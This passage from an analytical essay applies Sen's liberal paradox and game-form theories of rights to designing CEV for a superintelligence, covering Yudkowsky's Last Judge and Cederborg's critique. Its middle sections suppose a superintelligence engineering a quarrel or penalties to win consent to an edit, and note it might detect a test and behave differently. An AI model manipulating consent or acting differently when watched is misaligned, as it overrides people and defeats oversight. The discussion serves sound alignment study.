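| Best | Both in white | Conformist in blue, non-conformist in white |
| Second | Both in blue | Conformist in white, non-conformist in blue |
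| Third | Conformist in blue, non-conformist in white | Both in white |
| Worst | Conformist in white, non-conformist in blue | Both in blue |

Neither man knows what the other likes or will wear, so each picks the color with the better worst case. The conformist could get his last choice if he wears white, but nothing worse than his third if he wears blue, so he wears blue. By the same reasoning, the non-conformist wears white.

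The conformist would have preferred both of them in white, a state that differs from the actual one only in the colour of his shirt. If he is decisive over those two states, society has violated his right. But he chose his shirt himself and nobody interfered, so although he may regret his guess, he seems to have no grounds for complaint.

Decisiveness can also give a person more power than choosing his own shirt does. If the conformist is decisive whatever the other man wears, society must avoid both states in which the shirts differ. Choosing a shirt only rules out the two states in which he wears the other color, and whether the shirts match still depends on both men.

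The two accounts agree if the non-conformist owns only a white shirt and the conformist knows it, because the conformist's choice of shirt is then a choice of social state. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, conclude that the problem comes from carrying a preference over two states into choices among more than two. A single planner might reasonably be consistent in this way, but people who choose separately have no reason to produce results that are consistent when taken together.

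Pattanaik and Xu add that the outcome can change while everyone's preferences stay the same. If the two men hoped for the best instead of fearing the worst, both would wear white. An aggregation rule cannot represent this change because it always assigns the same choice to the same preferences. This is a serious objection to using such a rule to describe people's private choices, though it doesn't show that those choices will turn out well.

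### Sen's reply and Sugden's answer

Sen accepted part of the criticism. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) distinguished two aspects of liberty. The *process aspect* concerns whether a person is in charge of her private choices, whatever she achieves by them, and the *opportunity aspect* concerns whether she can achieve what she would choose in private life. Sen's theorem concerns opportunity, and he agreed with his critics that opportunity alone does not capture liberty. He had made the related point in 1983 that someone who would always pick vegetarian food seems to lose something if others serve it to her without offering a choice.

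But Sen thought a purely procedural account was just as incomplete. His example is a non-smoker's right not to have smoke blown in her face, which is a right to an outcome. A government might begin by forbidding people to smoke when others object. If that failed, it could forbid smoking in company, and then in all public places. Each rule creates a different game form, and the government chooses among them by how much smoke people breathe. Sen therefore calls the choice of game forms "parasitic" on outcomes.

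Suzumura and Yoshihara (2008), in *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights*, show how much can depend on that choice. A smoker and a non-smoker share a train compartment. If the smoker may smoke freely, he lights up and the non-smoker leaves. If he needs the non-smoker's permission, the non-smoker refuses and stays in clean air. Their preferences are the same in both cases. Suzumura and Yoshihara quote Sen's 1992 warning not to be "too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'". Sen wanted to know why a society permits some actions and forbids others, and he expected the answer to refer to outcomes.

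Sugden's position allows outcomes to matter. McQuillin and Sugden (2009), in *The representation of alienable and inalienable rights*, describe a social procedure by the actions that its rules allow and the consequences of each combination of actions. They leave out only the players' preferences. A right to freedom from hunger, for example, could be a power to ensure that one is not hungry, and a right to clean air could be a power to keep the compartment free of smoke. If the non-smoker has this power but puts up with the smoke out of politeness, her right is intact.

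McQuillin and Sugden call an action legitimate if it conforms to the rules, without presuming that the rules are morally justified. Sen's question of why the rules permit what they do is then about which rights people should have, and a theory of what rights are can leave it open. McQuillin and Sugden also draw on Adam Smith and Friedrich Hayek, for whom a person's freedom consists largely in having many independent chances to deal with others by agreement. People can have these chances without anyone ranking the results of all their dealings.

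According to Erasmo and Santori's *What should a liberal economist (not) do?* (2025), Sen thinks the difference between him and Sugden is exaggerated and blames a misunderstanding of his own ideas. Their definitions of a right do seem close, since Sen accepts that process matters and Sugden can describe powers over outcomes. But the remaining difference is large for CEV. If preferences help define Ann's right, one can ask whether to use her actual or idealized preferences, whereas if only her actions define it, her idealized self has no say until she acts.

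Gaertner and his co-authors do allow for hypothetical choices when a person cannot act. For example, a Hindu may have a right to a Hindu cremation, and someone else must carry out what he would have chosen. A superintelligence could do the same for a person in a coma. Ann is awake and has given her answer, so this exception doesn't apply to her.

### Why both still refuse

With the original payoffs, Ann and Ben are still in a prisoner's dilemma, so both refuse and each gets 1 instead of 3.

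"Neither" is the only *Nash equilibrium* of this game, meaning the only combination of actions from which nobody can gain by changing only their own action. Redefining rights removes the contradiction between Ann's right and Ben's, since each can refuse without stopping the other from refusing, but the result still violates the weak Pareto principle. Gotoh and colleagues explain that the economists who proposed game forms wanted a better account of rights and did not claim that Sen's impossibility would disappear.

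*Game forms, rights, and the efficiency of social outcomes* (Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini, 1997) distinguishes several senses in which rights can be inconsistent with the Pareto principle, and identifies the properties of a game form that lead to inconsistency under different notions of equilibrium. Suzumura and Yoshihara describe these results as several natural variants of Sen's theorem.

A simple version follows from Ann and Ben's case. Under unrestricted domain, any two people who each choose between two options in their own lives may have preferences like theirs. If they have no other actions, such as signing a binding agreement, their game form has no efficient equilibrium for some preference profiles.

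With other preferences, the conflict is milder. Suppose Ann and Ben each get 3 if both accept, 1 if both refuse, 2 for refusing alone and 0 for accepting alone. Both accepting ("both edited") and both refusing ("neither") are then equilibria. Their rights permit the result they both prefer but do not ensure it, because each will refuse if they expect the other to.

Prude and Lewd's case fits the new account less easily. As Pattanaik and Xu note, there is only one copy of the book, so someone has to decide who gets it, and the two men cannot both act on a right to read it. The rules therefore have to ensure that everyone can exercise their rights together, as Nozick claims they can. Peleg studied game forms that do this. If Prude and Lewd each owned a copy, Lewd would read his and Prude would not, and both might still prefer that Prude read the book and Lewd did not.

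The dispute over bedroom walls can also be treated as a game. Whatever the two colours are, either Ann or Ben would like to repaint, so the game has no equilibrium in *pure strategies*, in which each person settles on a definite action. Every colour scheme violates somebody's right under Sen's account, but none does under the game-form account, because each person paints their own walls, whatever combination results.

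An equilibrium does exist if they choose at random. If Ann gets 1 from a match and 0 from a mismatch, and Ben the reverse, each must choose a colour by tossing a fair coin, so the walls match half the time. A superintelligence could let them do this without deciding whose preference counts. But if it announced a definite forecast of both colours before they painted, one of them would have a reason to paint a different colour from the one forecast.

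### A superintelligence bound by refusals

Nozick's order of events suggests a simple design. The superintelligence first asks Ann and Ben whether they refuse to be edited, and rules out every state in which it edits someone who refuses. It then uses idealized preferences to choose among the remaining states. It must make refusal available and effective, and it may optimize everything else.

The design gives an answer in the mixed case, where Ann refuses an edit that both idealized people would welcome and Ben accepts his. Only "neither" and "only Ben edited" remain. Idealized Ann prefers the second by 3 to 0 and idealized Ben prefers it by 1 to 0, so the superintelligence edits Ben and leaves Ann alone. Both idealized people would like "both edited" even more, at 4 each, but Ann's refusal has made that state unavailable. The outcome satisfies the weak Pareto principle among the states that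 remain but violates it among all those that are technically possible. Whether this counts as a solution depends on whether Ann's refusal can make a state unavailable in the sense relevant to the principle.

A person's refusal also has to affect what happens to her. Pattanaik and Xu observe that a person with many possible actions has little freedom if they all lead to the same outcome. If Ann refused the edit and the superintelligence then calmed her with a drug in the water supply, her refusal would have achieved nothing, even though her brain was not edited in the way she refused. Her right has to cover every means of producing the change, so the designers need to define the change by its effect on her.

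### Arranging the circumstances of a choice

"Everything else" includes the circumstances in which Ann decides. Suppose the superintelligence announces that anyone who refuses will lose benefits worth 1.5. Subtracting that loss from the original payoffs makes refusing worth 2.5 to Ann if Ben accepts and −0.5 if he refuses, compared with 3 and 0 for accepting. She therefore accepts, Ben accepts for the same reason, and both are edited. Each could have prevented their own edit by refusing, and nobody loses any benefits because neither refused.

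Ann and Ben both end up with 3 instead of 1, which may be a reason to welcome this. If they had agreed to the penalty beforehand, it would enforce a bargain between them. But the superintelligence could just as easily use a larger penalty if the edit made Ann worse off.

Pattanaik and Xu discuss a similar threat. A wife in an orthodox society has a new legal right to go out alone, but her husband will punish her if she does. In one version, her payoff is 100 if she stays at home, 120 if she goes out unpunished and 10 if he punishes her. She stays at home, so he never punishes her. Pattanaik and Xu still judge that he has violated her right, because she would have gone out without the threat. In another version, going out unpunished is worth only 40 to her. She would have stayed at home anyway, so they see a potential violation but no actual one.

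The test is whether a person would act differently without the punishment. Ann and Ben would both refuse without it, so by this test the punishment violates their rights even though nobody is ever punished.

The same paper suggests a way to rule out such threats. For example, an employer might learn whether a worker practises Hinduism or Islam, and then decide whether to fire him. A rule that respects the worker's freedom of religion can let the employer fire him in both cases or keep him in both, but it can't let the decision depend on his religion. Likewise, the superintelligence could be free to set Ann's benefits at any level, as long as the level did not depend on her answer.

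Threats can also take the form of offers. McQuillin and Sugden adapt an example from Hayek in which a mine owner hires only workers who attend her church. Under one set of rules, a worker who takes the job can make his churchgoing part of the contract, and then needs the owner's consent to change it. Under another, he decides whether to attend church regardless of his job. The outcomes that each person can guarantee alone, and that the two can guarantee together, are the same under both sets of rules. McQuillin and Sugden therefore propose a richer description of rights, which also shows whether a person can give a right away. Under the second kind of rule, Ann could accept a house from the superintelligence without giving up her right to refuse the edit.

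These rules do not stop a superintelligence that acts before Ann answers. Suppose it predicts that she will refuse on an ordinary day but accept on the morning after a quarrel with Ben, when she is ashamed of herself. It can arrange a quarrel and ask her the next morning. It makes no threats or offers and treats her the same whatever she says. Because there is no punishment to remove, its conduct also passes Pattanaik and Xu's test.

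A further condition could rule this out by forbidding the superintelligence to choose the circumstances of a protected choice for their effect on the answer. The condition, the formula below and its numbers are original to this report.

Let V(c, yes) be the value of the result, by the superintelligence's own standard, if it asks Ann in circumstances c and she accepts. Let V(c, no) be the value if she refuses, and p(c) the probability that she accepts. An unrestricted superintelligence chooses the circumstances with the highest expected value:

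p(c) × V(c, yes) + (1 − p(c)) × V(c, no)

The superintelligence can raise this total by finding circumstances in which Ann is more likely to say yes. The condition replaces p(c) with a number q that is the same for all circumstances. The superintelligence can still consider how good each circumstance is for people, but it gains nothing by changing Ann's answer.

Suppose Ben has already accepted his edit, and the superintelligence adds up idealized payoffs, assuming that both would welcome the edits on reflection. The total is 8 if Ann accepts and 4 if she refuses. A quarrel lowers the total by 0.1. Without the condition, an ordinary day is worth 4, because she will refuse, and the day after a quarrel is worth 7.9, because she will accept. With the condition, an ordinary day is worth 4 + 4q and the day after a quarrel is worth 3.9 + 4q. The ordinary day is better by 0.1 whatever q is, so the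 superintelligence has no reason to cause the quarrel.

The condition has to apply to far more than the day the superintelligence asks. A system that ran schools and planned cities could raise people who would never think of refusing, or build neighbourhoods in which quick-tempered people could not get on. It would have to hold everyone's future answers fixed when evaluating those plans too. The condition excludes steering but permits the accidental influence that some plans would still have, since Ann has to grow up somewhere and decide on some day.

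It also removes some reasons to help. Explaining the edit clearly is useful partly because Ann may then give a better answer, but with q fixed the calculation leaves that benefit out. The designers could correct for this by valuing her understanding for its own sake, whichever answer she gives. It is harder to restore a reason to make Ann and Ben a joint offer, under which neither is edited unless both accept. The offer would benefit them only by changing their answers, so the superintelligence would have no reason to propose it, and Ann or Ben would have to think of it and ask.

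Nobody can enforce the condition just by watching what the superintelligence does, because an honest system might also happen to ask Ann after a quarrel. Pattanaik and Xu face the same problem with the employer, whose reasons for firing a worker matter more than the firing. They infer the reason from what the employer would have done if the worker had chosen differently. An AI's designers might be able to run that comparison by giving a copy of the system the opposite forecast of Ann's answer and seeing whether it still chose the same day. The comparison would be useless if the system recognised the test and behaved differently in it.

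## Who should draw the spheres: the aggregate or the designers

A superintelligence that lets people refuse needs a way to determine which matters each person may refuse. Even Ann's temper is not clearly hers alone, because it affects Ben, who lives next door. The designers could draw everyone's personal sphere before they start the system, or let the system work out which spheres people would want on reflection. Yudkowsky argued for leaving it to the system.

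### Yudkowsky's case against built-in rights

Yudkowsky argues against starting with an "individual dynamic", a procedure that gives each person her own extrapolated wish and never computes a collective one, though he thinks humanity might do well to end up with one. If humanity's collective volition favours individual rights, a collective procedure can replace itself with an individual one. The reverse is impossible, because under an individual procedure nobody has the authority to rewrite the rules for how people's separate wishes interact. Any mistake the programmers made in those rules would be permanent. Yudkowsky calls this a "one-way hatch", and says he would start with the individual procedure if only the reverse change were possible.

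The rules would have to define an individual, for example. A collective procedure can start with the humans alive today and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees. Infants are a harder case. Yudkowsky says the idea that a six-month-old baby should become a human adult exists in its genes and its parents, but not in its own mind. A procedure that followed only the baby's extrapolated wishes might turn it into a kind of super-infant instead. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a terrible mistake, but he is not certain that a later civilization would agree, and he doesn't want the programmers' choice of structure to settle the question in advance.

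One questioner told Yudkowsky it was troubling that CEV might let 80 percent of humanity disenfranchise the other 20 percent. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn about inalienable rights only from the people who believe in them, so if most of extrapolated humanity doesn't, the majority might win. He asked whether the questioner wanted a small minority's belief in a right to have power over people who did not share it. "Not over me, but over themselves," the questioner answered. Yudkowsky said that this would already be an individual dynamic. The questioner objected that libertarians do not impose their will on others, and Yudkowsky suggested that they go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind.

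Ann could give the questioner's answer too, since she claims no power over Ben's temper. Yudkowsky's reply works better against someone who wants to settle humanity's whole political order than against Ann. The programmers cannot avoid choosing for everyone. Yudkowsky admits this when he writes that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision". If the programmers leave out a right to refuse, they give other people a power over Ann that she never agreed to.

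His argument from error is harder to answer. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers building a superintelligence who sincerely fear getting it wrong. He would not want them to write in their own list of rights, and they would not want him to write in his, so he takes the advice he would give them and leaves his list out. He expects that if he wrote down ten rights, at least three would be wrong. Still, he guesses that the system humanity chose to succeed CEV would contain a bill of rights, perhaps one that bound every later system. He also expects the majority to say afterwards that the first system should never have put those rights to a vote.

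In the meantime, Yudkowsky's main protection is a possible "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve it or stop the system. The judge could not change the details, because that would amount to taking over the world. In his words, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." This might prevent a catastrophe, but it would do little to protect Ann, because a judge who objected only to the edit of her temper could block it only by giving up everything else the system offered humanity.

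### Which mistakes people could undo

Opt-out rights leave more room for a collective procedure than Yudkowsky suggests. If people can waive these rights, everyone who wants a collective procedure can join one, and a person who stays out doesn't prevent the others from joining. The others lose only power over people who refuse, and whether they should have that power is the question in dispute.

If the designers start with the aggregate, any later move to a right to refuse depends on the aggregate. If idealized people would all rather have both tempers edited, there is no obvious reason for a collective procedure to replace itself with one that lets Ann refuse. It may also edit her temper before considering whether to let her refuse. A right granted after the edit would let Ann refuse further changes, but she might no longer want her old temper back, and any later extrapolation of her wishes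 would start from the calmer Ann. If the designers instead start with a right to refuse and it turns out to be a mistake, Ann still has her temper and can accept the edit later. The delay leaves her and Ben each worse off by 2 for as long as it lasts, which could be serious if the intervention were a cure for a fatal disease.

The infant example is also a weaker objection to a right to refuse than to a full individual dynamic. An opt-out right leaves the default in place, which for a baby is to grow up among adults. The designers would still have to decide who may refuse for the baby and when the child may refuse for herself. They could get this wrong, but they would have far fewer decisions to make than if they had to write rules for every interaction between people.

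### Applying unanimity to rules

If the aggregate chooses the rights, people's unanimous preferences would select rules instead of outcomes, which might avoid Sen's conflict. The philosopher Jonathan Riley defends this approach in a reply to Sen based on John Stuart Mill. Riley applies the Pareto principle to the choice of a code of rights and to the choices individuals make that comply with it. He also distinguishes having a right from how its holder uses it. Society could then unanimously adopt a code under which Prude and Lewd each decide what they read. Their shared preference that Prude read the book would not allow society to overrule either of them.

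Gotoh and colleagues model people as ranking pairs of an outcome and the rule that produced it. Ann might like "both edited" if she and Ben had agreed to it, but dislike the same outcome if the superintelligence had imposed it. Someone who cares only about outcomes is indifferent between those two pairs, while someone at the opposite extreme cares only about the rule. Society chooses its rule before it knows people's preferences over outcomes, so each person says how she would rank the pairs under every possible profile of those preferences, leaving out any pair whose outcome the rule would not produce for that profile.

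The Pareto principle now requires society to prefer one combination of rule and outcome to another if everyone does, so it no longer guarantees an efficient outcome. Ann and Ben might both rather keep their tempers under a rule that lets them refuse than lose them under a rule that doesn't. Society must then prefer the first combination, even though both of them like the second outcome better in itself.

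In this model, a rule is libertarian if it gives everyone control over their purely private matters. A committed libertarian ranks every pair with such a rule above every pair without one, whatever people's preferences over outcomes are. Gotoh and colleagues prove that if at least one person is a committed libertarian, society can rank all pairs with libertarian rules above all others and still obey the Pareto principle. It can also treat everyone's rankings alike, so it doesn't matter who the libertarian is.

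Their proof has to exclude cycles. A cycle that led from a libertarian pair down to a non-libertarian one would have to come back up at some point. That step would require everyone to rank some non-libertarian pair at least as high as a libertarian one, and the committed libertarian never does. Sen's filter also needed only one liberal person, but she had to leave some of her preferences about outcomes uncounted. Here, her whole ranking can count, because it already includes her view of the rules.

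The designers still have an important choice to make. The theorem establishes that a suitable method of combining these rankings exists, but not that every method that obeys the Pareto principle will protect rights. Gotoh and colleagues identify their method by an extra condition. If even one person strictly prefers a libertarian pair to a non-libertarian one, society must rank the libertarian pair higher. Designers who adopted this method would build in a strong bias toward liberty before asking anybody what rights they wanted.

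### How Ann and Ben would vote

Let r be the value that Ann and Ben each place on having the right to refuse, apart from its effect on the outcome. The possible rules compare as follows under their original payoffs.

| Rule | Value to each person |
|---|---|
| No right to refuse | 3 |
| Right to refuse, no binding agreements | 1 + r |
| Right to refuse, with a binding joint offer | 3 + r |

If Ann and Ben care only about outcomes, having the right is worth nothing in itself to them (r is 0), and both vote to abolish it rather than keep it without binding agreements. Each votes to keep it only if having it is worth more than 2. Suppose it is worth 2.5 to Ann and 0.5 to Ben. Keeping the right then gives her 3.5 and him 1.5, while abolishing it gives them 3 each. They disagree, so the Pareto principle does not rank the two options. A superintelligence that added up the values would abolish the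 right, because the total is 6 without it and 5 with it, whereas the extra condition of Gotoh and colleagues would preserve it for both.

If the superintelligence can arrange a joint offer, Ann and Ben have no reason to abolish the right. They can both accept the edit and keep whatever value they place on having been able to refuse. Gotoh and colleagues obtain a related result for libertarian rules in general, constructing a game form that has at least one efficient Nash equilibrium for every profile. Ann and Ben can each secure at least 1 by refusing, so in their case the efficient equilibrium must be "both edited". Unlike a simple choice between accepting and refusing, the game form lets people's strategies respond to one another. It may also have inefficient equilibria. In the society of 1,001 people, where everyone would like the others to sign first, the joint offer may fail and the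 vote may again be between 3 and 1 + r.

People who care only about outcomes might also want the right as insurance. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the superintelligence has misunderstood the edit, in which case editing both people would leave each with −20. Without the right, each expects 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 20, or 0.7. With it, both refuse the edit and each gets 1. If the chance of error were 5 percent, each would expect 1.85 without the right, and they would vote to abolish it. But if the superintelligence is predicting how idealized people would vote, the same misunderstanding could affect its prediction, and the predicted voters might see no need for insurance.

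An aggregate of idealized preferences is even more likely to abolish the right in the mixed case, when idealized people disagree with the actual people the right protects. If reflection leads Ann and Ben to welcome their own edits, their idealized selves value "both edited" at 4 and "neither" at 0. The idealized selves know that the actual Ann and Ben will refuse, so they would keep the right only if it were worth more than 4 to them.

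### Why a negotiated CEV can reward cruelty

Thomas Cederborg, who studies what goals a superintelligence should have, thinks the designers have to build some protection in. He came to this view through a version of CEV in which delegates negotiate on people's behalf. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed an imaginary parliament for someone uncertain between several ethical theories, with delegates representing the theories. As Arbital explains, a delegate can use much of its limited influence on one decision that matters a great deal under its theory.

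The delegates bargain as though a random draw would make one of them dictator if they did not agree. This assumption gives minorities some power, because a majority that might lose the draw has a reason to compromise. Without it, 51 percent of the delegates could do whatever they liked to the other 49 percent.

The random draw also gives power to people who want to hurt others. Arbital gives an example in which 1 percent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 to an ordinary person and an empty future is worth 0, hell is worth −100. If the other 99 percent would all create heaven, the draw is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 to each of them. They would do slightly better to let the 1 percent use all the resources of the future in some harmless way, which is worth 0 to them.

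If the 1 percent wanted something only 10 times as bad as heaven is good, the draw would be worth 0.89, and the others would give up at most 0.11 to avoid it. So the more harm people want to do, the more they can demand. Kind people gain no similar advantage, since nobody has to make concessions to keep them from becoming dictator.

The 1 percent may be sincere. Cederborg imagines a few fanatics who believe that everyone else is a heretic and should suffer as much as possible. They will settle for a lesser punishment if it is certain, and the heretics' delegates agree because the alternative is a small chance of something far worse. Perhaps no one would still hold such views after ideal reflection, but the negotiation itself does not weaken them.

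Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in a note added to Arbital in 2023, calling it "more-than-sufficient reason" not to begin the negotiation from a random dictator. He wrote that anyone who could not reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV, and that unaided humans probably should not try anyway. This is a substantial concession about the negotiating procedure, but it does not commit him to building in rights. It could even support his view that programmers should not trust their own moral designs, since the random draw was part of a design meant to be fair.

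Replacing the draw is not easy. If the delegates vote instead, a narrow majority can again do as it likes. Another proposal would let them consider only actions that make nobody worse off, but Cederborg argues that among billions of people no action would qualify. He imagines two followers of ancient Egyptian religion and a pile of old temple stones. One thinks a powerful AI has a duty to use the stones to rebuild the older temple, and the other thinks its duty is to rebuild the newer one. Neither is cruel, and most people would happily let either have his way, but no use of the stones is acceptable to both.

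### A say over preferences about oneself

Cederborg proposes a modified CEV that counts a preference about a person only if it expresses concern for her well-being or she would approve of counting it. Under this rule, the fanatics could no longer threaten Steve, a man with no special influence over the project, because their wish to see him suffer would not count in the negotiation.

Under the rule, Ben's wish for quiet evenings counts only if Ann approves it, because it is a preference about her temper that does not express concern for her. If she approves, his 3 outweighs her 1 and the superintelligence edits her, so approving his wish has the same effect as accepting the edit. The same is true when Ben approves Ann's wish. Each would rather withhold approval whatever the other does, so both keep their tempers and get 1. Both can get 3 only if each can make their approval depend on the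 other's.

The exception for concern is risky. Fanatics may believe that punishment will save Steve's soul, so their wish to punish him would express concern for his well-being as they understand it. The designers could define well-being more narrowly, but then they would be writing a theory of the good life into the system. "Would approve" could also refer to either the actual or the idealized Steve. If idealized Ann would approve of Ben's wish, the superintelligence could count it even though the actual Ann objects.

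Cederborg also makes a claim that does not depend on the wording of this rule. He thinks no such system is safe for an ordinary person unless she has meaningful influence over the preferences it adopts about her. A superintelligence that wanted to hurt Steve would be good at finding ways around any restrictions, and could hurt him through whatever he cared about, so what it wants for him matters most. If billions of other people decide that, Steve has no particular reason to expect it to be good for him. Cederborg compares the group to a man who wants to upload his mind to a computer and leave his body behind. An AI that did what the man wanted would be disastrous for his cells, and an AI that does what a group wants may likewise not be good for the group's members.

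The comparison somewhat exaggerates the danger. Cells have no wishes that could influence the man's, whereas a group's preferences are built from those of its members, most of whom probably wish Steve no harm. But Cederborg does not need to show that the group will be hostile, because if it ever is, Steve's one vote among billions will not protect him.

### Comparing Cederborg's claim with Sen's theorem

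Cederborg also argues that no version of CEV can guarantee this influence. His example is Dave, who likes to crack his knuckles and wants to go on liking it. Everyone else wants him to stop liking it, and they all feel equally strongly. They disagree about nothing else, and nobody has any view about autonomy or about whether the group should get its way. An AI that does what the group wants will change Dave, while one that gives him meaningful influence over preferences about himself will leave him alone. Cederborg concludes that an AI with this safeguard cannot simply do what a group wants.

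This resembles Sen's theorem but makes a stronger assumption about what counts as a group's preference. Dave disagrees with the others, so there is no unanimous preference to change him, and a rule could leave him alone and still satisfy the weak Pareto principle. Cederborg gets his conflict from a single person and a single choice because he counts the preference of a large enough majority as the group's, whereas Sen requires unanimity and so needs a second right-holder and a cycle.

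That makes Sen's conclusion harder to escape. Someone could deny that a group "wants" to change Dave when Dave objects, or could define CEV so that it combines people's wishes only outside their personal spheres. Cederborg accepts that some cases of influence and group preference are unclear, but thinks this one is clear. I think his example shows that CEV, as Yudkowsky describes it, doesn't guarantee that Dave would be left alone. It doesn't show that CEV would always override him, because if people cared about autonomy, their collective volition might leave him alone or create a successor that was required to do so.

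Cederborg says that Steve is not asking for special treatment, because a system could give everyone this influence without contradiction. Whether that is true depends on what the influence is. If it is the final say over one's own affairs, in Sen's sense, then Gibbard's example of the bedroom walls showed that people cannot all have it, even if the rule ignores unanimity.

Gotoh and colleagues prove the same result more generally. If any two people each have at least two private options, each person's options can be divided into two groups. One person may want both of them to choose from corresponding groups, and the other may want them to choose from non-corresponding groups. Whatever they choose, one of them prefers to switch and has the right to insist on it. In their model, this rules out every libertarian rule based on decisiveness, so society can choose only among game forms.

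Cederborg's filter avoids the contradiction because it controls which preferences count and does not promise anyone a particular result. In the bedroom example, Ann's wish for matching walls is partly a wish about Ben's walls, so Ben can have it excluded, and Ann can do the same with his wish for different colours. The superintelligence may then choose any colours, which leaves neither of them any say over their own walls. The designers could give them that say by letting each person paint their own walls, as in a game form.

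Opt-out rights are also consistent, since everyone can refuse edits at the same time without creating a critical loop. So Cederborg is right about filters, refusals and permitted actions, but wrong if "meaningful influence" means the final say over outcomes. The consistent versions can still conflict with unanimity. Under his filter, Ann and Ben may both end up with 1 when both would prefer an outcome that gives them 3.

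### Where one person's sphere ends

Both approaches need a way to tell private matters from shared ones. Farrell gives the clearest formal account. What he calls the *Liberal Partition* groups states so that society chooses among the groups and individuals choose within them.

Society then does not choose between any two states linked by a series of private changes. In the society of 1,001 people, 1,001 private changes lead from a world in which nobody is calmer to one in which everyone is. The two worlds belong to the same group, although each person gets 1 in the first and 3 in the second. A partition can therefore remove from public decision a large effect that no single private choice produces.

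Farrell, quoted by Gotoh and colleagues, wrote that the dispute over the size of the groups was likely to "remain a major political issue", since larger groups leave more to individuals and smaller ones leave more to society. Gotoh and colleagues say they designed their model to make this dispute explicit, but they begin by assuming that some matters are uncontroversially private, such as how a person sleeps or what colour shirt she wears.

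They contrast these with matters in which people's actions interact. In one of their examples, a woman can marry Edwin only if he proposes, so neither can bring about the marriage alone. But a matter isn't always private when each person can act independently of the others. A smoker in a shared space can light up whether or not the non-smoker permits it, just as he can wear a red shirt whether or not she likes it. We treat smoking differently from the shirt because she has to breathe the smoke, and we think this gives her a claim that her dislike of red does not.

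Favouring private rights does not settle this dispute, even for a committed libertarian. A rule that lets the smoker smoke freely and a rule that requires the non-smoker's permission can both let everyone choose their own shirts. The smoker will probably prefer the first rule and the non-smoker the second, so unanimity does not help either. Gotoh and colleagues suggest ranking whole systems of rights by how much liberty each provides. They also want society to adopt one rule that stays the same whatever people prefer, and to compare any two pairs using only people's rankings of those two. Under these conditions, their construction lets one person's ranking of liberties decide between rules that give people different rights. If the smoking rule were chosen this way, one person's idea of liberty would decide whether the smoker needed the non-smoker's permission.

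Ann's temper is like the shirt in that the edit would change only her brain, and like the smoke in that her anger reaches Ben. If the size of the effect decided whose business her temper was, it would be more Ben's than hers, since the edit is worth 3 to him and keeping her temper is worth 1 to her. It might be better to separate what happens inside Ann from what she does to other people, so that Ben could have a right not to be shouted at but no right over her brain.

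This could also make the conflict much smaller. Suppose a ban on shouting at neighbours gave Ann and Ben each 2.5 of the 3 they would gain from the other's edit, but holding in their tempers made each of them worse off by 0.7. Each would then get 1 + 2.5 − 0.7, or 2.8. They would vote to keep the right to refuse if they valued it at more than 0.2, instead of more than 2. The designers would not have to write the ban, since people could decide later how much shouting to tolerate.

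Yudkowsky's warning about programmers' mistakes applies most to questions like shouting and smoking, where reasonable people draw the line in different places and a fixed answer could later prove wrong. It applies less to a narrow right to refuse changes to one's own brain, but extending that right to the whole body would require limits. If Ann refuses a cure for a contagious disease, she is refusing a change to her own body, but Ben may catch the disease and die. The designers could let the superintelligence protect Ben by isolating Ann, without changing her body. If isolation were impossible, they would have to decide how much danger to others justifies overriding a refusal, or leave that decision to the aggregate.

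## Would idealized people still care how others live?

Wherever we draw the boundaries of personal spheres, idealized people's preferences conflict with each other's rights only if they rank the outcomes in certain ways. If reflection never produced those rankings, a superintelligence that applied both rights and unanimity to idealized preferences would never face Sen's conflict. Sen hoped for something similar in actual societies. Saari and Petron quote his suggestion that liberty may ultimately rest less on rules for social choice than on "developing individual values that respect each other's personal choice".

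### Which rankings cause the conflict

In 1975, Julian Blau traced the conflict to *meddlesome* preferences. Rankings don't show how strong a preference is, so he compared preferences by position. A person's preference between two states is stronger than her preference between two others if the first pair encloses the second in her ranking, even if the pairs share a state at one end. She is meddlesome if, by this test, she cares more about a pair that somebody else controls than about her own.

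Ann fits this definition. From best to worst, she ranks "only Ben edited", "both edited", "neither" and "only Ann edited". Her own refusal moves the outcome up one place in her ranking, whatever Ben does. Ben's refusal moves it down two places, either from "only Ben edited" to "neither" or from "both edited" to "only Ann edited". Ben's ranking mirrors hers, so he is meddlesome too.

With two people, Sen's conflict arises only if both are meddlesome and each objects to the other's choice. Dougherty and Edward, in *The Probability of Sen's Liberal Paradox*, report Blau's finding that when two people each control a separate pair among four states, only 4 of the 5,625 logically possible profiles cause a conflict.

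The share of profiles that cause a conflict is higher for Ann and Ben, who can each refuse in two situations. Without ties, each can rank the four states in 24 ways, giving 576 profiles. A cycle occurs when Ann ranks "only Ben edited" above "both edited" above "neither" and Ben ranks "both edited" above "neither" above "only Ben edited", or when their roles are reversed. Each pattern fits 16 profiles and one profile fits both, so 31 of the 576, or about 5 percent, cause a conflict. These counts weight every profile equally, so they do not measure how often people who have reflected would hold such preferences.

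Blau's test also misses some conflicts in larger groups. In the society of 1,001 people, nobody is meddlesome toward any one neighbour, yet refusals still conflict with unanimity because everyone's small preferences about the others add up.

Dougherty and Edward also found more conflict in larger groups, but for a different reason. Their simulations placed people and 50 options at random in a square, assumed that each person prefers the options nearest to her, and gave each person the final say over randomly chosen pairs. With one pair each, the conditions contradicted each other in 1.5 percent of trials for 3 people, 27.4 percent for 41 and 70.3 percent for 60. Unanimity had little to do with the increase, since 3 people agreed on about 432 of the 1,225 pairs of options, but 41 people agreed on fewer than 4. Most of the contradictions in large groups were between one person's rights and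 another's, which cannot happen with opt-out rights. Contradictions became less common when people were placed in two tight clusters instead, so reflection might help if it made people more alike.

### Preferences that rule the conflict out

In 1981, Gaertner and Krüger proposed testing instead whether a person's preference about her own affairs is *self-supporting*, meaning that it holds whatever happens in other people's lives. In a strong form of this condition, Ann must rank every state in which she keeps her temper above every state in which she loses it. *On the possibility of Paretian liberalism* (2023) confirms that self-supporting preferences are enough to avoid Sen's result.

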